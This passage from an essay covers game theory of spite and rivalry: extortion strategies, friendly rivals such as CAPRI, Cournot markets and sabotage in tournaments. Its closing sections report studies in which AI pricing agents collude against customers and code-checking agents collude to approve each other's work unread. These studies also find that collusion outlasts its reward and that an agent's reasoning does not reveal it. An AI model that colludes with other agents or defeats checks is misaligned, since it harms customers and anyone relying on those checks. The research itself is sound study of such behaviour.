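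*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) describes another way spite can thrive in large populations. Some of the simulated players offered better terms to fellow prejudiced players than to others. Once this favouritism passed a threshold, the players who offered little and demanded much suddenly became dominant, and the jump was sharper in larger populations.

Some biologists argue that harming others indiscriminately is selfish rather than spiteful. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie argue that an animal in a small population harms its neighbours because its own offspring then face less competition. One of their examples is an animal that defends more territory than it needs. In their model, the amount of territory it holds is inversely proportional to the size of the population,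 and the animal benefits from holding it. This suggests that an agent with no interest in rank may still act as if it had one, because it benefits later from weakening a rival.

### Fields with few competitors

If the same logic applies to states or firms, having few competitors is dangerous. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) applies Schaffer's analysis to n states that meet in pairs over a prize. They can accept a given peaceful split or fight, and fighting consumes resources. The model implies that a state will settle with an equally strong opponent if it gets a share of at least n/(4(n − 1)). With a hundred states, that is about a quarter of the prize, so two equally strong states can agree on about half of all possible divisions. With four states, the minimum share is a third. If there are only two, they accept only an even split, and if they fight they spend resources worth the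 entire prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* similarly finds that selection in a finite population makes players enter contests more often, and try harder in them, than self-interested players would. Together they can spend more than the prize is worth.

Political scientists have argued about whether concern over rank is less of an obstacle to cooperation when there are more states. Suppose a treaty is worth 2 to one state and 3 to its partner. If there are only two states, the first falls behind by 1. If there are eleven and the first compares itself with the average of the other ten, it moves ahead by 1.7. Duncan Snidal argued that larger numbers generally ease the problem in this way. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replied that the argument rested on two inaccurate assumptions. The calculation above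 does depend on the state caring about the average, and a state that fears one particular neighbour would not be reassured by the presence of nine others.

The comparison with evolution also has limits. Ireland imagines two markets with two firms each. One firm adopts a new strategy that loses it 1 and its direct rival 10, while the two firms in the other market earn 2 each. The aggressor's −1 beats the other three firms' average of −2, so by Schaffer's criterion its strategy should spread. But the firms in the other market would hardly copy a bankrupt one. Selection among firms therefore probably favours spite only to the extent that the spiteful firms can stay in business.

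### How strong rank aims are in practice

One objection is that real rivals rarely have a β near 1. Morgan and Steiglitz expect β to be small in nature, because an animal's fate seldom depends on one encounter. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025) reports that earlier research attributes people's cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas mainly to strategic self-interest. If most players cared strongly about rank, they would cooperate much less.

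Other experiments are harder to interpret. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who refused to finish behind would reject anything below half, while a self-interested one would accept almost any offer. Chalub and Souza note that most real offers are slightly below half, and place real behaviour between self-interest and insuperable play. A sense of fairness would explain those offers equally well. *Evolutionary determinants of war* cites an experiment in which the stronger player often rejected an equal split and fought, at considerable cost to themselves. They may have wanted to come out ahead, or may have thought they deserved more.

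Even a low rank weight can be harmful. The table shows what happens in three of the games above when both players have the same β. The last column uses the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6.

| β | Lowest δ for stable cooperation | Investing game, payoff each | Hawk-dove game, average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 8 | −1 |
| 1 | never stable | 2 | −1 |

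In the investing game, a rank weight below two thirds makes no difference because investing is still the better choice whatever the other player does, but in the hawk-dove game, a weight of 0.1 eliminates almost everything the players had to gain. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 animals in a hawk-dove game with these proportions, and the number of hawks settled at 667 with a weight of 0, 815 with 0.1, and all 1,000 with 0.2. The critical weight is (C − V)/(C + V), so a mild rank aim does most harm when the cost of a fight (C) is only slightly higher than the value of the prize (V). *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* likewise finds that the effects it studies appear with weights arbitrarily close to zero.

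Theory does not yet predict which β evolves. In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, Karev (2024) let populations with different rank weights compete. Selection favoured β = 0 in one prisoner's dilemma and β = 1 in another. In his model, however, the weighted objective determines how fast a population grows. If mutual defection has a negative payoff, a population with β = 1 grows faster simply because its members count their opponents' losses as gains, whereas in real animals, valuing a rival's loss does not itself increase reproduction.

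An agent's rank weight can also change. Chalub and Souza mention experiments, which they consider weak evidence, in which older children pursued either points or a lead, whichever the game rewarded. Circumstances can affect firms similarly. When a market has room for only one of two companies, the one that falls behind may not survive to collect its profits, so even an owner who cares only about money has reason to act as if β were close to 1 until the other company leaves.

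## Strategies that never lose and still cooperate

An agent that wants the largest possible lead (a rank weight β of 1) will not keep cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Not finishing behind is a weaker goal, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, almost meets it. An opponent can take a 5-point lead by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates, but can't do so again without first cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, which erases the lead. Tit-for-tat is therefore never more than 5 points behind, or 0.005 points a round over 1,000 rounds.

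Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate in every round. In the limit of a long game without mistakes, refusing to finish behind does not lower their payoffs, so never losing is compatible with cooperating.

### Fixing the relation between two scores

A tit-for-tat player and its opponent end up with equal average scores, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a much larger family of "zero-determinant" strategies, which let one player impose a linear relation, not necessarily a fair one, between the two players' average scores.

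Such a strategy has to remember only the previous round. Suppose Alice wants to gain three times as much as Bob, where both count their gains from the 1 point they would get by always defecting:

Alice's average − 1 = 3 × (Bob's average − 1)

For each possible outcome of a round, she subtracts three times Bob's gain from her own to measure how far the outcome departs from this relation. Mutual cooperation, for example, gives 2 − 6 = −4. To get her probability of cooperating next, she starts with 1 if she cooperated in the last round or 0 if she defected, and adds a twenty-sixth of the departure.

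| Last round (Alice, Bob) | Points | Departure | Alice's next probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 0.27 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The departures, divided by 26, are the changes in Alice's tendency to cooperate from one round to the next. In a long game that tendency can't keep rising or keep falling, so the changes must average zero. The departures must then average zero too, and this is the relation she wanted. Nothing in the argument depends on how Bob plays, so he can't escape by varying his moves or by remembering more rounds than she does. (Press and Dyson's own proof uses determinants that equal zero, hence the name.)

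If Bob always defects, both players get 1. If he cooperates at random half the time, he gets 1.52 and Alice gets 2.56. If he always cooperates, he gets 1.91 and she gets 3.73. Alice's is an extortion strategy because Bob does best by cooperating every time, even though she then cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11.

Extortion only slightly reduces the players' combined payoff once the victim gives in. Together they earn 5.64 a round, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. The harm is clearer if welfare is measured by the payoff of the worst-off player, who gets 1.91 instead of 3. Alice could demand a larger share, but as her demand grows, her own score approaches only 4.33, while Bob's falls towards 1 and he loses any reason to cooperate.

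Bob may also refuse to be exploited. If he thinks Alice might relent, he can defect and hurt them both, like someone rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. But this is futile if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". A computer can convincingly commit in this way. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired people with computer players. Extortion earned the computers more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a machine. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

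### Why extortion does badly in large populations

Extortioners score poorly against each other. If Alice and Bob each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, neither gains anything and both get 1 point a round. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this objection in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). A successful strategy spreads, so its users increasingly meet each other.

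Generous strategies also fix a relation between the two players' scores, but they set it relative to the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation. If the opponent scores 1 point below 3, the generous player might score 1.5 below. A generous player therefore never finishes ahead, but two generous players get 3 points each. Dyson noted in the same discussion that the generous strategy won few matches in a tournament but scored highly, while the extortionate strategy won many matches but scored poorly.

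*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) calculates how generous a player can be and still resist replacement by other strategies. When selection is weak, no rival strategy has an advantage in replacing a generous one if the generous player's shortfall is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times the opponent's, where N is the population size. This limit is 1.25 in a population of three and approaches 2 in a large one. In simulations, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these strategies as expected by chance, except when the population was very small.

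Extortion may still help cooperation start. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that extortioners can drift into a population of defectors because they do no worse than the defectors around them. Cooperating then becomes advantageous. When the researchers removed extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size. Extortion lasted only in small populations, which also favour spite.

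### Partners, rivals and mistakes

In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) place generous strategies in a broader class called partners and extortionate strategies in one called rivals. A partner cooperates fully with itself and leaves the other player nothing to gain by exploiting it. A rival never ends with a lower average payoff than its co-player. According to Harvard University's *Partners and Rivals in Direct Reciprocity*, Nowak found that evolution always leads to either partners or rivals, and that only partners allow cooperation to evolve.

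A friendly rival belongs to both classes. Two friendly rivals can cooperate stably because neither can gain by switching strategies. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob can't average more than she does. Together they can't average more than 6 points a round, so Bob can't average more than 3, which he already gets by cooperating.

Tit-for-tat is a friendly rival only if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it and Bob defects by accident. Alice defects in the next round, Bob defects in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave them both defecting as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare but the game is very long, each player averages 2.25 points per round instead of 3.

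Forgiving some defections would restore cooperation sooner, but it would also let an opponent defect on purpose and get ahead. Alice has to forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival, but she sees only that Bob defected and can't tell whether he meant to.

### Searching for friendly rivals

In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) used a supercomputer to search for strategies that solve this problem. They considered strategies that never choose at random and base each move on the last one, two or three rounds. A strategy qualified if it cooperated with itself almost all the time when mistakes were rare, and if no opponent could get a higher average payoff than it did.

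| Rounds remembered | Possible strategies | Friendly rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹² |

So friendly rivals exist in enormous numbers, but they make up only about one in 2.6 million of the strategies with three rounds of memory. Murase and Baek picked out one that people can follow and named it CAPRI, after its five rules:

1. **C**ooperate as long as both players have been cooperating.
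2. **A**ccept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. **P**unish the other player's defection by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. **R**ecover from mutual defection by cooperating as soon as either player has cooperated.
5. **I**n all other cases, defect.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use CAPRI and Bob defects by mistake in round 4.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
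| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects (rule 3) | Cooperates (rule 2) | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |

After round 5 their scores are level again. Because of the mistake, each got 5 points in the two disturbed rounds instead of 6.

If Bob had defected on purpose, Alice would have done the same thing in round 5. But if he then defected again instead of accepting the punishment, she would follow the fifth rule and keep defecting. After three rounds of mutual defection, he could restore cooperation by cooperating alone for one round, which would return the 5 points he took. Alice never has to guess his intentions, because he must give up the same number of points to resume cooperation either way.

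Alice needs to remember a third round to prevent a trick. Bob could defect, accept his punishment, and then defect again in the same round that she resumes cooperating. In the last two rounds, she would have defected and then cooperated, while he cooperated and then defected. The same two rounds would have occurred if she had defected by mistake and he had punished her, in which case she should cooperate. If she remembered only two rounds, she would cooperate in both cases, and Bob could repeat the trick forever.

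CAPRI has practical advantages too. It doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, and Alice can announce that she is using it, because Bob can't use that knowledge to get ahead.

The strategy is much less friendly to players who never retaliate. If Alice defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, she cooperates for one round to accept her punishment. No punishment comes, so the fifth rule applies and she goes on defecting. Her opponent then gets 0, the lowest possible payoff, in almost every round, although the players' combined payoff falls only from 6 to 5. Murase and Baek wanted a strategy that exploits such players, because otherwise they could multiply among friendly rivals and leave the population open to defectors.

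A strategy that never finishes behind also does not necessarily score well. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well against every mix of opponents.

### Larger groups

With three or more players, it is harder to know whom to punish. If Bob defects after Charlie did, Alice can't easily tell whether he is correcting Charlie's mistake or attacking the group. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) presents a version of CAPRI that solves this by counting each player's defections since the last round in which everyone cooperated. The players with the fewest defections defect until everyone has defected equally often, and then all cooperate again.

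Suppose three players each decide whether to put a unit into a pot, which is then doubled and divided equally. Alice holds back her unit by mistake, and in the next round she contributes while Bob and Charlie hold back theirs. Each player gains 1 over the two rounds, but would have gained 2 if everyone had contributed both times.

For n players, this strategy must remember 2n − 1 rounds, or 5 rounds for three players and 19 for ten. Any friendly rival must remember at least n rounds. A larger group also escapes mutual defection less easily, because all but one of its members must cooperate by mistake in the same round. With four players who each make a mistake once in 10,000 moves, that would take about 250 billion rounds on average. Cooperation is similarly hard to break, and simulated groups of four cooperated 97.8 per cent of the time. Murase and Baek proved that no other strategy has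 an advantage in replacing theirs when there are two players, but they could not prove this for three or more.

Even for two players, it is unclear whether evolution would find such rare strategies. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) simulated populations in which strategies with up to three rounds of memory could appear. When everyone played everyone else, only about one in a thousand players were friendly rivals. Large populations favoured ordinary partners and small populations favoured ordinary rivals, so combining the two qualities brought little extra benefit.

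The result changed when the researchers divided the population into 1,000 pairs. Players competed within their pair but occasionally copied someone from another pair. Friendly rivals took over and cooperation came close to 100 per cent, even when its benefits were too small to sustain it in an undivided population. Friendly rivals scored well enough for players in other pairs to copy them, and they did not lose to their neighbours. An ordinary partner might also score well enough to be copied, but each imitator then lost to the defector beside it. A rival could beat its neighbour but scored too little to be copied.

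This success required at least about one new strategy for every thousand attempts to copy another pair. At lower rates, more forgiving cooperators gradually replaced the friendly rivals, and defectors eventually exploited those cooperators. New strategies prevented this by exploiting the forgiving players early.

### A prize for finishing ahead

For a friendly rival, a tie is good enough, but many real contests reward only the winner. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested how such a reward affects cooperation. In the experiment, 102 biology students in Kiel played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, without being told how long the game would last. Each player earned €0.30 a round if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the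 other player nothing.

In every pair, each player could also receive €5 if the pair earned more than €0.30 a round, a reward meant to keep pairs from getting stuck in mutual defection. Fifteen pairs had no other bonus. In 18 pairs, one player chosen at random could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. In another 18 pairs, either player could win it. The €10 bonus was large, since 49 rounds of full cooperation would have earned each player only €14.70 before bonuses.

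| | No €10 bonus | One player could win it | Either player could win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were cooperative | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per player and round, before any bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

In 18 pairs, only one player could win the bonus for finishing far enough ahead of their partner, and ten of these players did. Two of the ineligible partners also finished that far ahead, although they had nothing extra to gain.

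Becks and Milinski also found that nine individual players behaved generously without the €10 bonus, while 19 behaved like extortioners with it. An extortioner's partner could earn more by cooperating more, but this raised the extortioner's earnings by a larger amount. Many partners retaliated by defecting, even though this reduced their own earnings. Their defections pushed the extortioners' earnings below those of players in the generous pairs, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

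The partners' resistance didn't make extortioners more cooperative, although the researchers had expected it to. Extortioners were no more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and they became less likely to where only one player could win the bonus. When asked whether they would play with the same person again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), partners gave generous players an average of 2.0. They gave extortioners 5.1 where only one player could win the bonus, but 3.5 where both could, perhaps because those partners had been trying to extort too.

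The evidence for extortion is weaker than the evidence that the bonus reduced cooperation. Becks and Milinski looked for extortioners only among players who had finished at least 10 per cent ahead, and they acknowledge that the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The fall in cooperation and earnings doesn't depend on how those players are classified. The fall also fits the theory, because two friendly rivals would have tied and neither would have received the €10.

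### Unequal power and other limits

A player can punish exploitation only while still in the game. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student in each group played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others for 60 rounds. In 29 of the 46 groups, this central player could replace either partner every ten rounds with a third student, who earned nothing while waiting.

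Thirteen of the 29 central players with this power became extortioners, compared with one of the 17 without it. These extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1. In the 16 groups where central players had the same power but did not extort, each side earned 22.1 cents per game. Extortion therefore hardly changed the total (43.2 cents against 44.2) and mainly moved money from the weaker players to the stronger one. A few partners resisted, but the central players usually replaced them soon afterwards.

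The guarantees also depend on the game being long, because they concern average payoffs. An opponent who exploits CAPRI once and then defects forever stays 5 points ahead, which is a negligible 0.005 points per round over 1,000 rounds but 1 point per round over five. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) note in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that players have fewer zero-determinant strategies to choose from when they care less about later rounds than earlier ones.

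Alice must also know enough about the payoffs. She needs the exact numbers to extort the share she wants. She doesn't need them to play CAPRI, but one defection each leaves the players even only if their defections do equal harm. If Bob's defection harms her ten times as much as hers harms him, she can follow all five rules and still fall far behind.

The theory also assumes that neither player can remove the other. In the ferry contest, the fare cut put the rival out of business, so it could not retaliate in a later round. A friendly rival gives its opponent good reason to cooperate while the game lasts, but it has no protection against a move that ends the game.

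These results also don't cover effects on outsiders. If the two ferry companies treated a high fare as cooperation and a price cut as defection, they could use CAPRI to keep the fare at 12. Neither company would fall behind the other, but forty islanders would still be unable to afford the crossing.

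## Contests that benefit people outside them

Trying to outrank rivals has looked mostly harmful so far because only the players' payoffs counted. It can be beneficial overall once their customers' payoffs count too. For example, the islanders would be better off if the two ferry companies competed harder.

### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition. Customers gain the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, which here is half the square of total output.

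A cartel that maximises joint profit produces 60 units in total and charges 60. A self-interested firm does best by producing half of what its rival leaves of the 120, so two such firms produce 40 each and the price is 40. If each firm maximises its lead instead, the first firm's objective is the price times the difference between the two outputs:

(120 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = (120q₁ − q₁²) − (120q₂ − q₂²)

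The first firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest at q₁ = 60 whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore produce 60, and the price falls to zero.

| | Output each | Price | Combined profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 30 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Self-interest (β = 0) | 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Partial rank aim (β = 0.5) | 48 | 24 | 2,304 | 4,608 | 6,912 |
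| Pure rank aim (β = 1) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

In general, each firm produces 120/(3 − β). If each firm valued its rival's profit as much as its own, β would be −1 and the two would produce exactly what the cartel does, leaving customers just as badly off. The price of zero in the example arises only because production costs nothing. If each unit cost 20 to make, firms that cared only about rank would charge 20.

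The higher total depends on the firms being about equally efficient. Suppose one firm's costs rise to 60 a unit while the other's stay at zero. If both were self-interested, the costly firm would produce nothing, the other would charge 60, and the total would be 5,400. With pure rank aims, the costly firm makes 30 units and sells them at 30 each, half of what they cost. It loses 900 but cuts its rival's profit by 1,800. Customers still benefit, gaining 4,050 instead of 1,800, but the total falls to 4,950.

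### Copying the most successful firm

Firms can arrive at the competitive price without wanting to beat anybody. Vega Redondo (1996) modeled firms that copy whichever firm is doing best and occasionally experiment. He proved that in the long run they all reach the Walrasian outcome, in which the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

Suppose both firms produce 40 and earn 1,600 each, and one of them tries 50. The price drops to 30, so that firm earns 1,500 and its rival 1,200. The firm earns 100 less than before but more than its rival, so the rival copies it. The same thing happens if one of them then tries 60. A firm that later cuts back to 50 earns 500 while the other earns 600, so the other doesn't copy the cut. Imitation here works as if β were 1, as it does in any population that competes in a single contest.

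*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) shows that the proof fails if firms' fixed costs differ even slightly. The firms then spend some of their time at every output level that they could all adopt together. In the paper's experiments, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behaviour well. In *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025), firms can switch between copying the leader and working out their own most profitable output. Some industries then settle at the ordinary self-interested output. If firms choose the wrong rule as often as they choose the wrong output, an industry of three or more firms can even drift to the cartel's output.

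### Paying managers to beat rivals

Some boards pay their chief executive partly for outperforming other firms. This filters out luck that affects the whole industry, such as a rise in fuel prices, but it also gives the executive the goal of ranking above rivals. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020) found in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* that such pay was associated with larger sales volumes and more advertising. They call this aggression sabotage because an executive who floods the market to hurt a rival also destroys value for the firm's own shareholders. Customers would presumably see the extra supply as a benefit.

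Members of illegal cartels were about 60 per cent more likely than other firms to give their executives rank incentives, but among these members the incentives were not linked to aggressive competition. When the authorities broke up a cartel, its members were about five times as likely as usual to drop the incentives. Shareholders seem to favour rank incentives most when a cartel keeps executives from responding to them by competing aggressively. Bloomfield and colleagues call their evidence on this mechanism suggestive, because firms choose both how to pay executives and whether to collude.

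### Prizes for the best performer

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed that a prize for rank can lead workers to put in exactly the right amount of effort. Suppose two salespeople can each bring in sales worth e, plus or minus some luck, by putting in effort that costs them e²/20. Extra effort is worth its cost up to e = 10, where each brings in 10 at a cost of 5. Their employer can't observe effort, so she gives a prize of 20 to whoever sells more and nothing to the other.

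If the difference in their luck is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, one more unit of sales raises a salesperson's chance of winning by one twentieth. With a prize of 20, that increase is worth 1 to the salesperson, the same as the extra unit is worth to the employer. Both salespeople therefore choose 10. Their combined sales average 20, the same as the prize, so the employer breaks even and each salesperson expects to be 5 better off. The employer only has to know who sold more, and a recession that hurts both salespeople equally doesn't change the ranking.

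The size of the prize matters because people can compete too hard or too little. A prize of 30 leads each salesperson to bring in 15 at a cost of 11.25, which reduces the surplus per person from 5 to 3.75. A prize of 10 reduces it by the same amount because they work too little. But if each salesperson also enjoys coming first, and that enjoyment is worth 10 to them, a prize of 10 is enough to get the right amount of effort. The employer can then rely on their desire to come first in place of part of the prize.

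### When contestants can sabotage each other

Now suppose each salesperson can also ruin the other's sales, and that ruining a given amount takes twice as much effort as selling it. Ruining one unit improves the chance of winning as much as selling one does. With a prize of 20, each therefore sells 10 units and ruins 5 of the other's. Each is left with 5 units of sales after 7.5 units' worth of effort, so holding no contest would have been better. The employer's best option is to cut the prize to about 7, but even then the surplus is only 0.8 per person.

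In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm had 160 students address letters and stuff envelopes for half an hour, in groups of eight. Everyone earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. A $25 bonus for the most productive member of each group raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per person. When the students' ratings of one another helped determine who won the bonus, output was about 2.5 envelopes lower than with the bonus alone, and lower than with no bonus.

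The students in that version credited their rivals with about two envelopes fewer than an independent letter carrier did. Only 60 per cent had expected the others to report their output correctly, and those who feared sabotage worked less. Students competing for the bonus also marked their rivals down by almost one envelope when the ratings couldn't affect anyone's pay. That difference was barely significant, but it suggests that a contest can produce some hostility even when competitors gain nothing from it.

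*Sabotage in Tournaments* reports a laboratory experiment in which a wider gap between winners' and losers' pay increased both effort and sabotage, so a larger prize does not solve the problem. Participants used the destructive option less when the instructions called it "sabotage". In their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) note that contestants mostly attack the most able rival, so the best people may decide not to enter. Voters, spectators or customers then lose the person whose victory would have benefited them most.

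Sabotage can also deprive customers of a choice directly. Chowdhury and Gürtler give an example from the 1890s, when the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. But not every attack on a rival hurts outsiders. The survey also mentions advertisements in which the soup maker Progresso pointed out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained monosodium glutamate. Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4 to 5 per cent, but the advertisements gave useful information to shoppers who wanted to avoid the additive.

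### Effort that only helps to win

Contests can be wasteful even without sabotage. In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each player's chance of winning a prize V equals the player's share of everyone's spending. A player who spends x while the others together spend y expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − x, so the player gains by spending more until Vy/(x + y)² falls to 1. If n equal players all do this, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize.

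Two players competing for a prize of 100 therefore spend 25 each, or 50 per cent of the prize between them. Ten players spend 9 each, or 90 per cent in total, and each can expect to gain only 1. A rank aim increases spending. With two players, it multiplies each one's spending by 1 + β, so at β = 1 they spend the full 100 between them.

Whether the money spent on a contest is a loss to society depends on what it buys. If ten companies compete for a city licence by lobbying officials, their spending does nothing for residents. If they compete by improving bus shelters, residents benefit from the losers' efforts as well as the winner's, and the contest is worthwhile if the shelters are worth more than they cost. A race between ten laboratories to develop the same vaccine falls somewhere in between, since they may duplicate most of one another's work, yet patients may get the vaccine sooner.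 In a contest to persuade people, effort can do harm if false claims win.

### Cooperation at customers' expense

The two firms with zero costs face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to hold back output. If both produce 30, they earn 1,800 each, and if both produce 40, they earn 1,600 each. If one produces 40 and the other 30, the first earns 2,000 and the second 1,500. When both produce 30 instead of 40, the firms together earn 400 more, and their customers are 1,400 worse off.

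Language models have also cooperated in this way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents based on Google's Gemini choose quantities over ten rounds. With the agents treated as sellers, the game is the market above at an eighth of the scale. Each agent started at the self-interested output of 5 and by the fifth round had cut it to 3.75, the output of a cartel. Output rose again as the last round approached. Yao and colleagues call 3.75 the social optimum, which is correct only if we count just the two agents' welfare.

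Much simpler programs can learn to keep prices high too. In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published experiments with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates from experience how profitable each action will be. Their programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then ran what they described as the first test of whether language models would do the same without instructions to collude. Their agents also kept prices high.

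There are signs in real markets that pricing software can learn to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Sellers on Amazon have also changed prices in patterns consistent with collusion. Neither pattern proves that the software learned to collude, but the petrol station research suggests that margins rose because the programs were responding to each other.

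Other results are more reassuring. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that it is also harder when agents differ in patience, because the less patient one has more reason to undercut. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. It paired seven standard learning algorithms with one another and with themselves for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, but when UCB played against itself, the price stayed close to the maximum.

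Bichler and colleagues could move language models towards high or competitive prices by changing how they used them. Agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries and revised a range of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. A regulator therefore can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone. Reading the agent's written reasoning isn't enough either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found no link between how much they colluded and how faithfully their reasoning reflected their behaviour.

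### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

An obvious remedy for collusion is to stop rewarding it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes an October 2026 test of this remedy with pairs of agents that check computer code and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept work only after reading the other's complete log, but messages are limited to 200 characters, so no log fits. Agents earn 10 points when their verdict matches the quality of the work, which makes accepting profitable. After a few rounds, many pairs accept each other's work based on a summary, which harms anyone who relies on the checks.

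Cahyono saved 45 pairs' histories at the point where this had happened twice, and resumed each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then broke the rule.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
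| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. Replacing one agent only partly stopped the collusion. Without the reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent kept breaking it in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward, collusion often returned. Among Gemini pairs, it formed within five rounds in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

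Removing the cause did work. Once complete logs could fit into a message, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, which suggests that they had adapted to an impossible rule rather than developed a preference for colluding. The game is also not a market. Cahyono tried two market games but could not tell whether collusion had persisted in them, because new agents did not compete to begin with. Earlier research found that Q-learning programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, and price-fixing by language models might be equally fragile.

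### Rivalry between groups

Competition can also make people cooperate with those on their own side. One theory is that human cooperation grew out of repeated dealings within groups and rivalry between them, and that neither is enough alone. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea on three small language models that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in tournaments of six agents. In one version, each agent played all the others for the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. A third version combined these, with agents on teams playing both teammates and opponents.

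Two of the models, Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperated most in the combined version. Qwen3 cooperated in 32 per cent of moves, compared with 22 per cent without teams and 23 per cent when it met only the other team. For Phi4 the figures were 43, 21 and 13 per cent. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most (59 per cent) when it met only the other team, though it did worst on questions about how the game worked.

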